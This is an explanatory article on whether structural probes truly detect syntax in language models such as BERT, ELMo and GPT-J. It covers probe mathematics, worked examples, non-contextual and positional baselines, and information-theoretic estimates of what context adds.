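# Do syntactic probes detect syntax? Baselines, parser comparisons and nonsense-sentence tests of the structural probe

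## How a structural probe reads a parse tree, and what is inferred from it

A structural probe is a small trained model that recovers the grammatical structure of a sentence from the vectors inside a language model. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford University introduced it in 2019, and it did much to popularize probing as a way to study what language models learn about grammar. Language models train on plain text with no grammatical annotation. Many researchers have therefore concluded that if a very simple probe can find sentence structure in a model's vectors, the model acquired that structure on its own. Whether this conclusion is justified depends on how the probe works and what else could give it a high score.

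### Dependency trees and treebanks

The structural probe uses dependency trees, one of several ways linguists represent a sentence's syntax, or how its words combine grammatically. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it grammatically depends on, called its head. In "Book me the morning flight", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), "me" and "flight" depend on "book", and "the" and "morning" depend on "flight". "Book" has no head and is the root of the tree. Every other word has exactly one head, so a sentence of n words has n − 1 links, and exactly one path leads from the root to each word.

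A full dependency tree also gives each link a direction, from head to dependent, and a label such as "subject" or "object". The structural probe ignores both and tries to recover only which words are linked, which is a large simplification. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, count 125 possible trees for a five-word sentence without direction and labels, and just over a billion with them.

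Tree distance is the number of links on the path between two words. It can differ sharply from linear distance, the number of positions between them in the sentence. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the chef has no food, although "store" comes just before "was" and the sentence contains the string "the store was out of food". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away. A system that predicts how the story continues would benefit from recognizing that "was" goes with "chef" rather than "store".

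The correct trees come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their parses. Annotators draw the trees by hand or correct an automatic parser's output. For some older English treebanks, a program used rules to convert an earlier style of annotation. Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, whose parsing sections consist of Wall Street Journal text. Many later studies use Universal Dependencies, a shared annotation scheme with almost 200 treebanks in more than 100 languages. A tree is correct only by the conventions of its annotation scheme, and schemes differ, for instance on whether the preposition or the noun is the head of a phrase like "to Houston".

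### Word vectors and layers

Inside a language model each word is a vector, a long list of numbers. Much of the work with structural probes concerns BERT, a model from Google that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Its vectors have 768 numbers in the smaller version, BERT-base, and 1,024 in BERT-large. (BERT splits rare words into pieces; Hewitt and Manning averaged the pieces to get one vector per word.)

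Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, describe how BERT produces its vectors. BERT first gives each word a starting vector that combines the word's identity with its position. This is a non-contextual embedding, so "flight" in fifth place starts out the same whatever the other four words are. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large, and each layer recomputes every vector using the others. The result is a contextual embedding, which can reflect that this "flight" is something to book and that it leaves in the morning. A probe works on the vectors of a single layer, so researchers usually train one probe per layer and compare the results.

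### The probe and its training

The probe itself is one matrix, B. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, reasoned that a model must store many kinds of information in its vectors, so that distances in the full space need not look like a tree. A linear map could pick out the part of the space that does. Write hᵢ and hⱼ for the vectors of the i-th and j-th words of a sentence. The probe subtracts one from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and takes the squared length of the result:

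D(i, j) = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

This number is the probe's estimate of the tree distance between the two words, T(i, j). Training adjusts B until the estimates come as close as possible to the treebank's distances. For one sentence of n words the error is

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ | T(i, j) − D(i, j) |

and training minimises the sum of these errors over all sentences of the training set. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating. The language model does not change during any of this. Nor does B change from sentence to sentence: one matrix has to produce the right distances for every sentence, including new ones, and this is what gives the method its bite.

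B has as many columns as the word vectors have numbers, and the experimenter chooses the number of rows, k. For BERT-large, a square matrix has about a million entries, while one with 64 rows has about 65,000. Hewitt and Manning found that parsing accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128, so whatever the probe detects lies in a small part of the space.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and left the reason open. Coenen and colleagues gave a geometrical reason, which is that plain distance cannot reproduce most trees. In the example, "flight" has three neighbours, "book", "the" and "morning", each one link from "flight" and two links from one another. If plain distances had to match these, "flight" would lie exactly halfway between "book" and "the", and also between "book" and "morning". Then "the" and "morning" would be the same point,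 although they should be two apart.

Squared distance removes the problem. If the root is placed anywhere, and every other word is placed one unit from its head in a direction at right angles to all other steps, then by Pythagoras two words separated by m links are at squared distance m. Coenen and colleagues used this construction to prove that any tree of n words fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions. They added that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a model could build an approximate tree by placing each word a random step from its head, without computing the whole layout first. This makes it plausible that a network could store trees in this form, but it is not evidence that BERT does.

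The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree of the estimated distances, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It can be built by joining the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. Hewitt and Manning also trained a second probe, in which the squared length of a single transformed vector approximates the word's depth, its number of links from the root. Depth gives each link a direction, since the deeper word is the dependent. The debate over what probes detect has mostly concerned the distance probe.

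### A worked example

These are the tree distances for "Book me the morning flight":

| | book | me | the | morning | flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| me | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| the | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| morning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| flight | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose B maps the word vectors into four dimensions. A perfect map could put "book" at (0, 0, 0, 0), "me" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "flight" at (0, 1, 0, 0), "the" at (0, 1, 1, 0) and "morning" at (0, 1, 0, 1). The squared distances between these points are exactly the numbers in the table. Now let the probe make one mistake and put "the" too close to "morning", at (0, 1, 0.9, 0.7). Its estimates become:

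| | book | me | the | morning | flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| me | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 3 | 2 |
| the | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| morning | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| flight | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 0 |

The training error for this sentence is 0.16. The closest pair is now "the" and "morning", at distance 0.9, so the recipe joins them first. It then joins the three pairs at distance 1: "book" with "me", "book" with "flight", and "morning" with "flight". All five words are now connected, so the recipe leaves out the true link between "the" and "flight", at distance 1.3, because it would close a loop.

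One of the two scores in common use is UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score. It is the percentage of the correct tree's links that the predicted tree also contains, ignoring punctuation. Here the predicted tree contains three of the four links, so the score is 75 per cent. UUAS depends only on which pairs of words are linked, so it is a weak measure of how well the probe places words that are far apart in the tree.

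DSpr, the distance Spearman, covers all pairs of words. For each word, it ranks the other words by true distance and by predicted distance, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. In the example (leaving out each word's zero distance to itself), the correlations are 0.94 for "book", 0.95 for "me", 0.82 for "flight" and 0.63 each for "the" and "morning", averaging 0.79. Hewitt and Manning averaged first over sentences of the same length and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words, so that the most common lengths would not dominate the result. Both scores depend only on the order of the distances, so if the probe doubled every estimate, the training error would rise sharply but neither score would change.

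A UUAS score means little by itself. In this example, joining each word to the next, with no model or probe, correctly links "book" with "me" and "morning" with "flight", scoring 50 per cent.

### What Hewitt and Manning claimed

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) calls the idea the syntax distance hypothesis. It holds that there is a linear transformation of a model's vector space under which the distances between word vectors encode parse trees. The experiments supported the hypothesis for two language models, BERT and ELMo. BERT-large's best layer reached a UUAS of 82.5, compared with 59.8 for the strongest of the comparison vectors that Hewitt and Manning thought incapable of parsing.

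Their abstract calls this evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry", which is a strong claim given that the fit is only approximate. In an exact embedding, every link would have a squared length of 1. When Coenen and colleagues applied the probe to BERT-large, the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to about 2.5 for others. They suspected that the variation was systematic and that BERT's syntax had a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks. The variation could also mean that the tree is only part of what the probe found.

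Hewitt and Manning were more careful in the discussion at the end of their 2019 paper than in the abstract. They wrote that they had set out to test one very strict hypothesis, that the distance between every pair of words is a global property of the vector space, and they described their study as "limited to testing that hypothesis". They did not present the probe as a measure of syntactic knowledge in general, and they expected a deeper network to parse better than the probe.

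Hewitt's post distinguishes studies that train a probe from studies that observe a model performing its own task, for example to see whether it prefers the right verb form after a long subject. Hewitt wrote that a probe cannot show whether a model has learned some phenomenon, only whether the model encodes it in a form that this particular probe can extract. A linear probe could therefore miss syntax that a model stores in a non-linear form, and it could succeed by using information that only correlates with syntax.

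In the post's example, Hewitt applied the probe to sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close in the recovered trees, even when the verb had the wrong form. But the trees also contained errors no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. Hewitt was again cautious, offering the result as a suggestion for further study and pointing out that this was not the usual agreement test, because the model had already seen the verb.

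### The inference that others drew

Later readers were often less cautious than Hewitt and Manning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell quote one paper that cites their work for "impressive degrees of syntactic structure" in BERT-like models, and remark that Hewitt and Manning were more reserved. Manning and Hewitt soon made a broader claim themselves. *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (2020), which they wrote with three co-authors, argues that language models learn major aspects of the hierarchical structure of language. By 2026 some authors treated the matter as settled. Chen and Chin's *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) begins from the statement that structural probing has established that large language models encode syntactic structure.

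Most probing studies in the wider literature reach the same conclusion. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes of any kind, 85 per cent reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues allow that some of this may be publication bias, since positive results are easier to publish. Even without that bias, more studies of the same design would not settle whether the models represent syntax if the inference from a high score to a syntactic representation is weak.

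Concluding from a probe's score that a model's vectors represent syntax requires the first five premises below. The stronger conclusion that the model uses this syntax also requires the sixth. A premise can hold in part, when something other than syntax explains some but not all of the score. If a premise fails, the argument from the probe fails too, but the model might still represent syntax.

1. The probe recovers the trees well. A single average can hide a great deal here. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each grammatical relation separately and found that recovery varied widely. Links within set phrases did very well. Links from a main clause to an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because", were among the worst, and these are the sentences where syntax has the most work to do.

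2. The trees do not come from information available without context. "The" nearly always depends on a noun shortly to its right. A vector that records only the word and its position could support that guess, and many others like it. The score of a contextual embedding is evidence about the model's handling of sentences only as far as it exceeds what non-contextual embeddings achieve.

3. The probe did not learn to parse. It trains on correct trees, so some of its success may be its own work. Hewitt and Manning thought this unlikely for so simple a probe, since it did poorly on non-contextual vectors. But simplicity is a matter of degree, and one way to examine it is to compare the structural probe with a perceptron probe, a parser with the same parameters and a different training goal. Chen and Chin tried another way round. They compared questions such as "What did she think he ate?", "What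 did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she see him eat?", in which the second subject is always one link from its verb. Relative to the "see" version, the probe's distance between the two words shrank with "think" and grew with "expect", in all 13 models they tested. Nothing in the probe's training target rewards such a difference, so it must come from the vectors. How much of an ordinary UUAS score comes from the vectors is a separate matter, which their design leaves open.

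4. Nearness of words does not explain the result. Most links in English are short, and a probe that had found only linear distance would get many of them right. Vigneaux and colleagues found that recovery falls steeply as the linked words move apart over the first few positions, in each of the five models in their main comparison. Some of that decline would appear even in a model with perfect syntax, if long links are simply harder. The telling cases are those where the tree and the word order disagree, as with the chef and the store.

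5. The words' meanings do not explain the result. People book flights, so the vectors of "book" and "flight" may lie close together for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell take the separation of the two from generative linguistics, where a sentence can be well formed and still be nonsense. Noam Chomsky's famous example is "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously". Ordinary treebank sentences make sense, so on them a probe that reads grammar and a probe that partly reads meaning can get the same score.

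6. The model's behaviour depends on the trees. Information can sit in a vector without playing any part in what the model goes on to predict. Chen and Chin distinguish two ways in which it might play a part: a change to one internal vector may alter the vectors computed after it, or the model's actual output may rely on the information. They tested for the first and left the second open. Vigneaux and colleagues, writing in August 2026, said that nobody had yet proved that models exploit the encoding that structural probes detect.

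## What word vectors and word positions give without context

Researchers estimate how much of a probe's score comes from a language model's handling of sentences by training the same probe on simpler vectors, called baselines, and comparing the results. Beating a probe trained on noise would show very little, because that probe would do no better than random guessing. Hewitt and Manning wanted baselines that had features useful for training a parser but could not parse on their own.

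If a baseline lacks simple information that the model's vectors contain, such as word order, the comparison counts that information as syntax. If the baseline already contains some syntax, the comparison understates what the model has learned. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) also separates the effect of context from the effect of training. It probes the vectors of single words to check that the recovered information depends on context, and probes the same network with random weights to check that the language model learned it.

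### The 2019 baselines

Hewitt and Manning compared BERT and ELMo with four baselines.

- **Linear** joins each word to the next in a chain, with no vectors and no probe. Later papers call it Path. The chain has as many links as the true tree, so its UUAS is simply the share of true links that join neighbours.
- **ELMo0** is the bottom layer of ELMo, an older language model that reads each sentence in both directions. This layer computes a vector from the letters of a single word. The vector carries no trace of the other words, or of where the word stands.
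- **Decay0** replaces each ELMo0 vector with a weighted average of all the ELMo0 vectors in the sentence. The weight halves with every step away from the word. In the middle of a long sentence, a word's own vector makes up a third of the average and its two neighbours a sixth each. Adjacent words therefore get similar vectors.
- **Proj0** passes the ELMo0 vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights. A recurrent layer reads the words one by one and keeps a running state, so each output mixes the current word with a fading trace of earlier ones. A second pass from the other end adds a trace of later words. Proj0 has the same capacity as ELMo1, ELMo's first trained layer, but none of its training.

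Decay0 and Proj0 let other words influence a word's vector, so they are not strictly non-contextual. But the way they mix words is fixed or random, not learned from language data.

These are the scores on the Penn Treebank test set, with the lead of BERT-large's best layer over each row:

| Vectors | UUAS | DSpr | BERT-large's lead (UUAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 55.7 |
| Linear | 48.9 | 0.58 | 33.6 |
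| Decay0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 30.8 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 22.7 |
| ELMo1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 5.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | – |

BERT-large leads the chain by 33.6 points but leads Proj0 by only 22.7, so using Proj0 as the baseline removes about a third of the apparent gain. On DSpr, it cuts the lead by more than half, from 0.28 to 0.13. Because ELMo0 and Decay0 did not substantially beat the chain, Hewitt and Manning doubted that the probe had learned to parse. They also looked at the trees from Proj0 and found mostly simple departures from the chain, but enough of those departures were correct to put Proj0 10.9 points above it.

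Proj0 is a matched comparison only for ELMo. Training the recurrent layer raised the score from 59.8 to 77.0, a gain of 17.2 points. BERT is a different and much deeper kind of network, so its lead over Proj0 reflects both training and design.

Arps and colleagues made the matched comparison for multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages. Their probe, DepProbe, extends the structural probe with a second linear map that names the grammatical relation between each word and its head. It also gives links a direction, so they could count how often it found the correct head, a stricter measure than UUAS. On English web text they got these percentages:

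| Vectors from multilingual BERT | Correct head | Correct relation | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | 37.8 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| Trained word vectors, random layers above | 41.9 | 66.4 | 32.0 |
| Trained layer 0 alone | 45.6 | 65.4 | 33.7 |
| Fully trained model | 74.2 | 87.1 | 67.9 |

The lead over the strongest baseline is 28.6 points for heads, so most of what context contributes here comes from training. The same holds in the other four languages tested, although the lead is only 19.8 points in Arabic.

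Random layers made BERT's word vectors slightly worse for finding heads, whereas a random recurrent layer more than doubled ELMo0's score. Word position probably explains the difference. ELMo0 has no information about word order, and the recurrent layer adds some. BERT's layer 0 already includes each word's position, and random mixing makes that information harder to recover.

### Why ELMo0 falls below the chain

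ELMo0's word vectors do worse than a rule that ignores the words, because ELMo0 gives every occurrence of a word the same vector. In "we sent the chef to the store", the two occurrences of "the" fall on the same point, whatever matrix the probe uses. Their distance is zero, so the spanning tree joins them first. That link is never correct, and it uses up one of the tree's six links.

The probe also has trouble with the remaining links. Both instances of "the" are exactly the same distance from "chef", so which one goes with which noun is left to chance. In a long sentence with many nouns and several prepositions, the probe may correctly place articles near nouns in general but cannot match each article to the right noun. The chain avoids this problem because in English the right noun is often the next word.

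Still, 26.8 is well above chance, so the words provide a good deal of information about the tree even without their order. A tree of n words uses n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so a random tree contains any given link with probability 2/n, or 10 per cent for a sentence of 20 words.

Vigneaux and colleagues probed a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that an earlier team had trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its UUAS was no higher than 9.3 at any layer, about the level of random trees. They concluded that knowing which words tend to occur in the same sentence is not enough to recover any trees. But the model's vectors should still differ from word to word, and with ELMo0, those differences alone were enough for a UUAS of 26.8. The very low score may therefore reflect something other than missing syntax.

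### Combining the word with its position

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used baselines that include both the word and its position. They trained probes on layer 0 of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts the next word. All three models add a position vector to the word vector.

They also built a baseline by joining each word's FastText vector end to end with BERT's vector for its position. The FastText vector has 300 numbers and reflects which words tend to appear near that word in a large collection of web text. The position vector has 768 numbers. Joining them into one vector of 1,068 numbers let the probe weight word and position independently.

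A linear probe can do more with this than one might expect. Because the map is linear, it places each word at the point for its position, shifted by an amount that depends only on the word. Take "Book me the morning flight" again, and suppose the map has two dimensions. Let the positions lie along a line, one unit apart, and let two of the words have a shift:

| Word | Point for the position | Shift for the word | Final point |
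|---|---|---|---|
| book | (1, 0) | none | (1, 0) |
| me | (2, 0) | none | (2, 0) |
| the | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1) | (4.5, 1) |
| morning | (4, 0) | (0, −1) | (4, −1) |
| flight | (5, 0) | none | (5, 0) |

The closest pairs are "book" and "me" at squared distance 1, "the" and "flight" at 1.25, and "morning" and "flight" at 2. All three are true links. The last link should join "book" to "flight", but the spanning tree joins "me" to "morning", at distance 5. The tree scores 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the chain, although no word's vector depends on the other words.

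The shift for "the" is useful in many other sentences too. It puts "the" at the same distance from a noun one place to its right as from a noun two places to its right, so it handles "the flight" and "the morning flight" equally well. The link between "book" and "flight" is harder to capture. Other shifts would fix this sentence, but each word has to keep the same shift in every sentence, whatever words come between the verb and its object.

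### Guessing a tree from the sentence's length

The Majority baseline ignores the words altogether. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell computed it from the training sentences as follows:

1. Sort the sentences into groups by length.
2. For each length n, draw a graph with one node per position, from 1 to n.
3. Give each pair of positions a weight equal to the number of training sentences in which the tree links them.
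4. Find the spanning tree with the largest total weight, and predict it for every sentence of that length.

For sentences of more than 40 words, which are too rare to give reliable counts, they used the chain instead.

Suppose the training data has 100 three-word sentences. The first and third words are linked in 90 of them, the first and second in 60, and the second and third in 50. The Majority tree links the first word to both of the others and gets 150 of the 200 links right. The chain, which links each word to the next, gets 110.

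The total weight of a tree is the number of links it would get right on the training sentences, so no other fixed guess for a given length can beat the Majority tree on those sentences. Its accuracy on new sentences depends on how similar their trees are to those in training.

Short sentences have few possible trees. By Cayley's formula, n words allow nⁿ⁻² trees with undirected, unlabelled links, so five words allow 125. A random guess at a five-word tree gets 40 per cent of the links right on average. Real trees also cluster in a small part of this set. In English, links drawn as arcs above the sentence seldom cross, and only 55 of the 125 trees have no crossing arcs. The number of possible trees grows quickly with length, to 100 million for ten words, but links still tend to be short and their arcs still seldom cross.

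A sentence has many more possible trees when links have directions and labels. Any of the n words can be the root, and each of the n − 1 links can have any of k labels, which gives n · nⁿ⁻² · kⁿ⁻¹ trees. With k = 36, the value Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used for Universal Dependencies, a five-word sentence has 5 · 125 · 36⁴ possible trees, or about 1.05 billion. They argued that this larger space makes it harder for a probe to exploit statistical regularities.

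The results for multilingual BERT support them only in part. Layer 0 alone gives the correct relation for 65.4 per cent of English words, so the labels are also far from evenly distributed, and the count of a billion overstates the task's difficulty. But requiring both head and relation to be correct widens the trained model's lead over layer 0 from 28.6 to 34.2 points.

On ordinary web sentences, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found that the structural probe's DSpr on BERT-large was only 0.078 higher than the Majority tree's. On RoBERTa the lead was 0.074. These leads are much smaller than BERT-large's lead of 0.28 over the chain in 2019, although the treebanks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. (Replacing the words with nonsense leaves the Majority score unchanged, which makes it a convenient reference point for Jabberwocky sentences.)

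### Whether the baselines contain syntax

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wrote that their baselines "inherently contain *no* syntax", because no word's vector depends on the other words in the sentence. They argued that the high scores of such baselines are reason enough to be cautious about claims that language models know syntax.

In one sense they are clearly right. Compare these two sentences:

- The chef who went to the store was out of food.
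- The chef went home after the store was out of food.

In both sentences, "chef" is the second word, "store" the seventh and "was" the eighth. A non-contextual embedding therefore gives each of these words the same vector in both sentences, and any probe must assign the same distances between them. But "was" belongs with "chef" in the first sentence and with "store" in the second, so no probe on these vectors can get both right. These baselines cannot capture a sentence's structure where it depends on the other words.

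The objection is that syntax also includes general facts about words, above all their parts of speech. Linguists classify words as nouns, verbs or articles largely by how they combine with other words. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, trained small classifiers to see how much of this a word's own vector reveals. From ELMo's layer 0 they could identify the part of speech with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, of 90.4. With context the score was 96.7. When they told the classifier which word was the head and asked for the grammatical relation, it scored 80.4 from layer 0 and 93.9 with context. (Naming a link is easier than finding it, so these scores do not translate into UUAS.)

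Part of speech and position together narrow down the tree considerably. Vigneaux and colleagues report roughly 800,000 links in the Penn Treebank's training sentences, and five of the 42 relations account for half of them. These five relations link prepositions to the words they modify, nouns to the prepositions before them, articles and similar words to their nouns, nouns to other nouns that they modify, and subjects to verbs. For articles, 90 per cent of the links span at most three positions, so a probe that can recognise an article and its position can predict roughly where the noun is.

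The depth probe, which estimates how far each word is from the root, shows the value of word identity even more clearly. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe on ELMo0 found the root of 54.3 per cent of sentences without any information about word order, compared with 2.9 per cent for the chain. The root is usually a verb, and a word's vector alone is often enough to identify it as a verb.

It is less clear how much of this syntax is in the vectors and how much the probe learns from the treebank. Arps and colleagues randomized every weight in multilingual BERT, which removed any syntax the model had learned, yet the probe still identified the correct relation for 58.4 per cent of English words. Random vectors are enough to tell words apart, so the probe can learn the usual role of each frequent word from the annotated trees. With trained word vectors below the random layers, accuracy rose to 66.4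 per cent. The 8-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the model's training improved the word vectors for this task. For finding heads, the gain was 4.1 points in English, but in Arabic the score fell from 38.9 to 31.0.

The claim that the baselines contain no syntax holds for random word vectors and for the chain, but it is too strong for trained word vectors. The call for caution still stands, because a high baseline score shows that regularities of words and positions can produce much of a high probe score, whether or not one calls those regularities syntax. But because trained word vectors contain some syntax, a lead over layer 0 leaves out some of the model's grammatical knowledge and reflects the part that depends on the rest of the sentence. That is the relevant part for testing whether the vectors contain a sentence's tree.

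Nearby words can supply some of this remaining part. Tenney and colleagues gave a classifier on ELMo's layer 0 access to one word on either side as well. This closed 72 per cent of the gap to the full model, averaged over their tasks. This result may help explain why Proj0 does so well, since its random layer mixes each word with its neighbours.

### Why layer 0 is a weaker baseline in recent models

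Unlike BERT and GPT-2, many newer models use rotary position encoding. In each layer, these models compare two words by multiplying a vector computed from one with a vector computed from the other. Rotary encoding first rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its word's position. The product then depends on the difference between the angles, and therefore on how far apart the words are. The rotation affects only this comparison, and the model doesn't add the position to the word's own vector.

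Vigneaux and colleagues studied two models of this kind, GPT-J and ModernBERT (a recent successor to BERT). At layer 0 of these models, as in ELMo0, every "the" in a sentence has the same vector, so a probe on that layer has no information about word order. Layer 0 is therefore a weaker baseline than in BERT, and the gain from context measured against it includes any gain from word order.

Layer 0 includes position vectors in BERT but not in GPT-J, which uses rotary positions, and this could easily distort a comparison between them. If each model's gain is measured from its own layer 0, GPT-J could appear to gain more from context than BERT simply because it starts with less. Vigneaux and colleagues report a best UUAS of 81.5 for BERT-base and 78.3 for GPT-J, a difference of 3.2 points, while ELMo0, which has no position information, scored 22.1 points below the chain baseline. The same difference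 in layer 0 affects methods that subtract it from later layers before probing, as *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) does to reduce the influence of word meaning. The subtraction removes the word vector and the initial position vector in BERT, but only the word vector in a rotary model.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied BERT-large and two newer models with rotary encoding, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, but avoided layer 0. They compared their probes with a baseline based on linear distance and with the distances between the model's vectors without a trained map. The probes did far better than the linear baseline. They also beat the untransformed vectors overall, but did about as well as them on links ten levels down in the tree. These vectors come from the same layer as the probe's input and already contain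 context, so the second comparison measures what the trained map adds.

Measuring what context adds in a rotary model requires a baseline that gets its position information from outside the model. FastText vectors combined with BERT's position vectors would work for any model, since neither comes from the model under study.

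## How to measure what context adds

A language model may beat a baseline in UUAS because the baseline vectors lack information about the tree, or because they contain it in a form that the probe cannot extract. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) set out to measure the information itself, in bits. They concluded that a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence does, which makes it unclear what a probe could discover.

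### Information in bits

Pimentel and colleagues used two tasks that are simpler than recovering a tree. In one, the probe names a word's part of speech. In the other, it gets the vectors of a word and its head and names the grammatical relation between them, so it never has to find the link. Call the correct label T. Without any evidence, the uncertainty about T is its entropy:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

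Two equally likely labels give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the vector R and knows exactly how likely each label is given that vector. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows these exact probabilities, but a probe can estimate them. It assigns a probability to every label, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Apart from sampling error, the cross-entropy is never below H(T | R), and it gets closer to H(T | R) as the probe improves. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. This differs from the usual advice, which is to keep probes simple so that they cannot learn the task. In terms of mutual information, learning the task is the same as finding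 the information in the vectors.

### Why the vectors contain no more than the sentence

The argument rests on a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

Computing something from R cannot add information about T, though it can lose some. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the syntax than the sentence does. BERT's training doesn't change this, because mutual information includes everything that an ideal reader with perfect knowledge of the language could infer from the sentence.

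For the two amounts to be equal, different sentences must also produce different vectors. The sentence can then in principle be recovered from its vectors, so no information is lost. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT because two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved that under mild conditions, two different texts give different final vectors with probability one in decoder-only models. These models process text from left to right and include GPT-2 and Llama. They also made about 5 billion comparisons between the vectors of different texts and found no two alike, and they reconstructed 100 texts from GPT-2's vectors without an error. The proof does not cover BERT, which uses context from both directions, but the assumption seems safe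 there too.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, under this definition, looking for syntax in contextual embeddings is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance.

### The gain over a single word

The total is fixed, but it is still possible to ask how much of it depends on the rest of the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues did this with a control function, which strips the context from a vector. It first maps the contextual embedding back to the word it stands for, then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the information lost in the process:

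G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

By the data-processing inequality, the true gain is never negative.

Suppose a treebank has two equally frequent nouns, "chef" and "flight", and T is whether the noun is the subject or the object of its verb. "Chef" is the subject three times out of four, and "flight" one time out of four. Overall the two labels are equally likely, so H(T) is 1 bit. Knowing the noun leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If the whole sentence always determines the label, H(T | R) is zero and the true gain is 0.81 bits.

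Estimates of the gain depend on the probes. Suppose the probe on the words is perfect, and the probe on the contextual embeddings always gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent. The second probe's cross-entropy is 0.15 bits and the estimated gain is 0.66 bits. With too little training data, that probability might be only 55 per cent. The cross-entropy would then be 0.86 bits and the estimated gain −0.05 bits, although the true gain has not changed. A poor probe on the words inflates the estimate. The errors cancel if both cross-entropies are too high by the same amount, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also points out.

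### BERT's gain in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues measured the gain for multilingual BERT on Universal Dependencies treebanks. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks with varied settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. These are the results, in bits, when the control function looks up FastText vectors:

| Language | Part of speech: gain | Relation: uncertainty left by FastText | Relation: uncertainty left by BERT | Relation: gain |
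|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Indonesian | −0.03 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Urdu | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Marathi | 0.14 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Telugu | −0.00 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Basque | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
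| Turkish | −0.13 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

For parts of speech, the estimated gain is positive in only five languages. The negative values must be estimation errors, which Pimentel and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of learning to recover a word's identity from its contextual embedding with limited data. For relations, the gain is positive in every language, but even in English it is only 12 per cent of the initial uncertainty of 4.48 bits. They concluded that multilingual BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline.

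The 12 per cent makes the contribution of context look smaller than it is. FastText alone removes 3.48 of the 4.48 bits, so context could remove at most 1.00 more, of which BERT removes 0.55. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes reporting probe scores this way, as a share of the range between a floor, which simple inputs already reach, and a ceiling, which the full input allows. If the full sentence determines every label, BERT covers 55 per cent of that range in English but only 4 per cent in Turkish. The same calculation gives BERT-large 56 per cent on the structural probe, with Proj0's UUAS of 59.8 as the floor and 100 as the ceiling.

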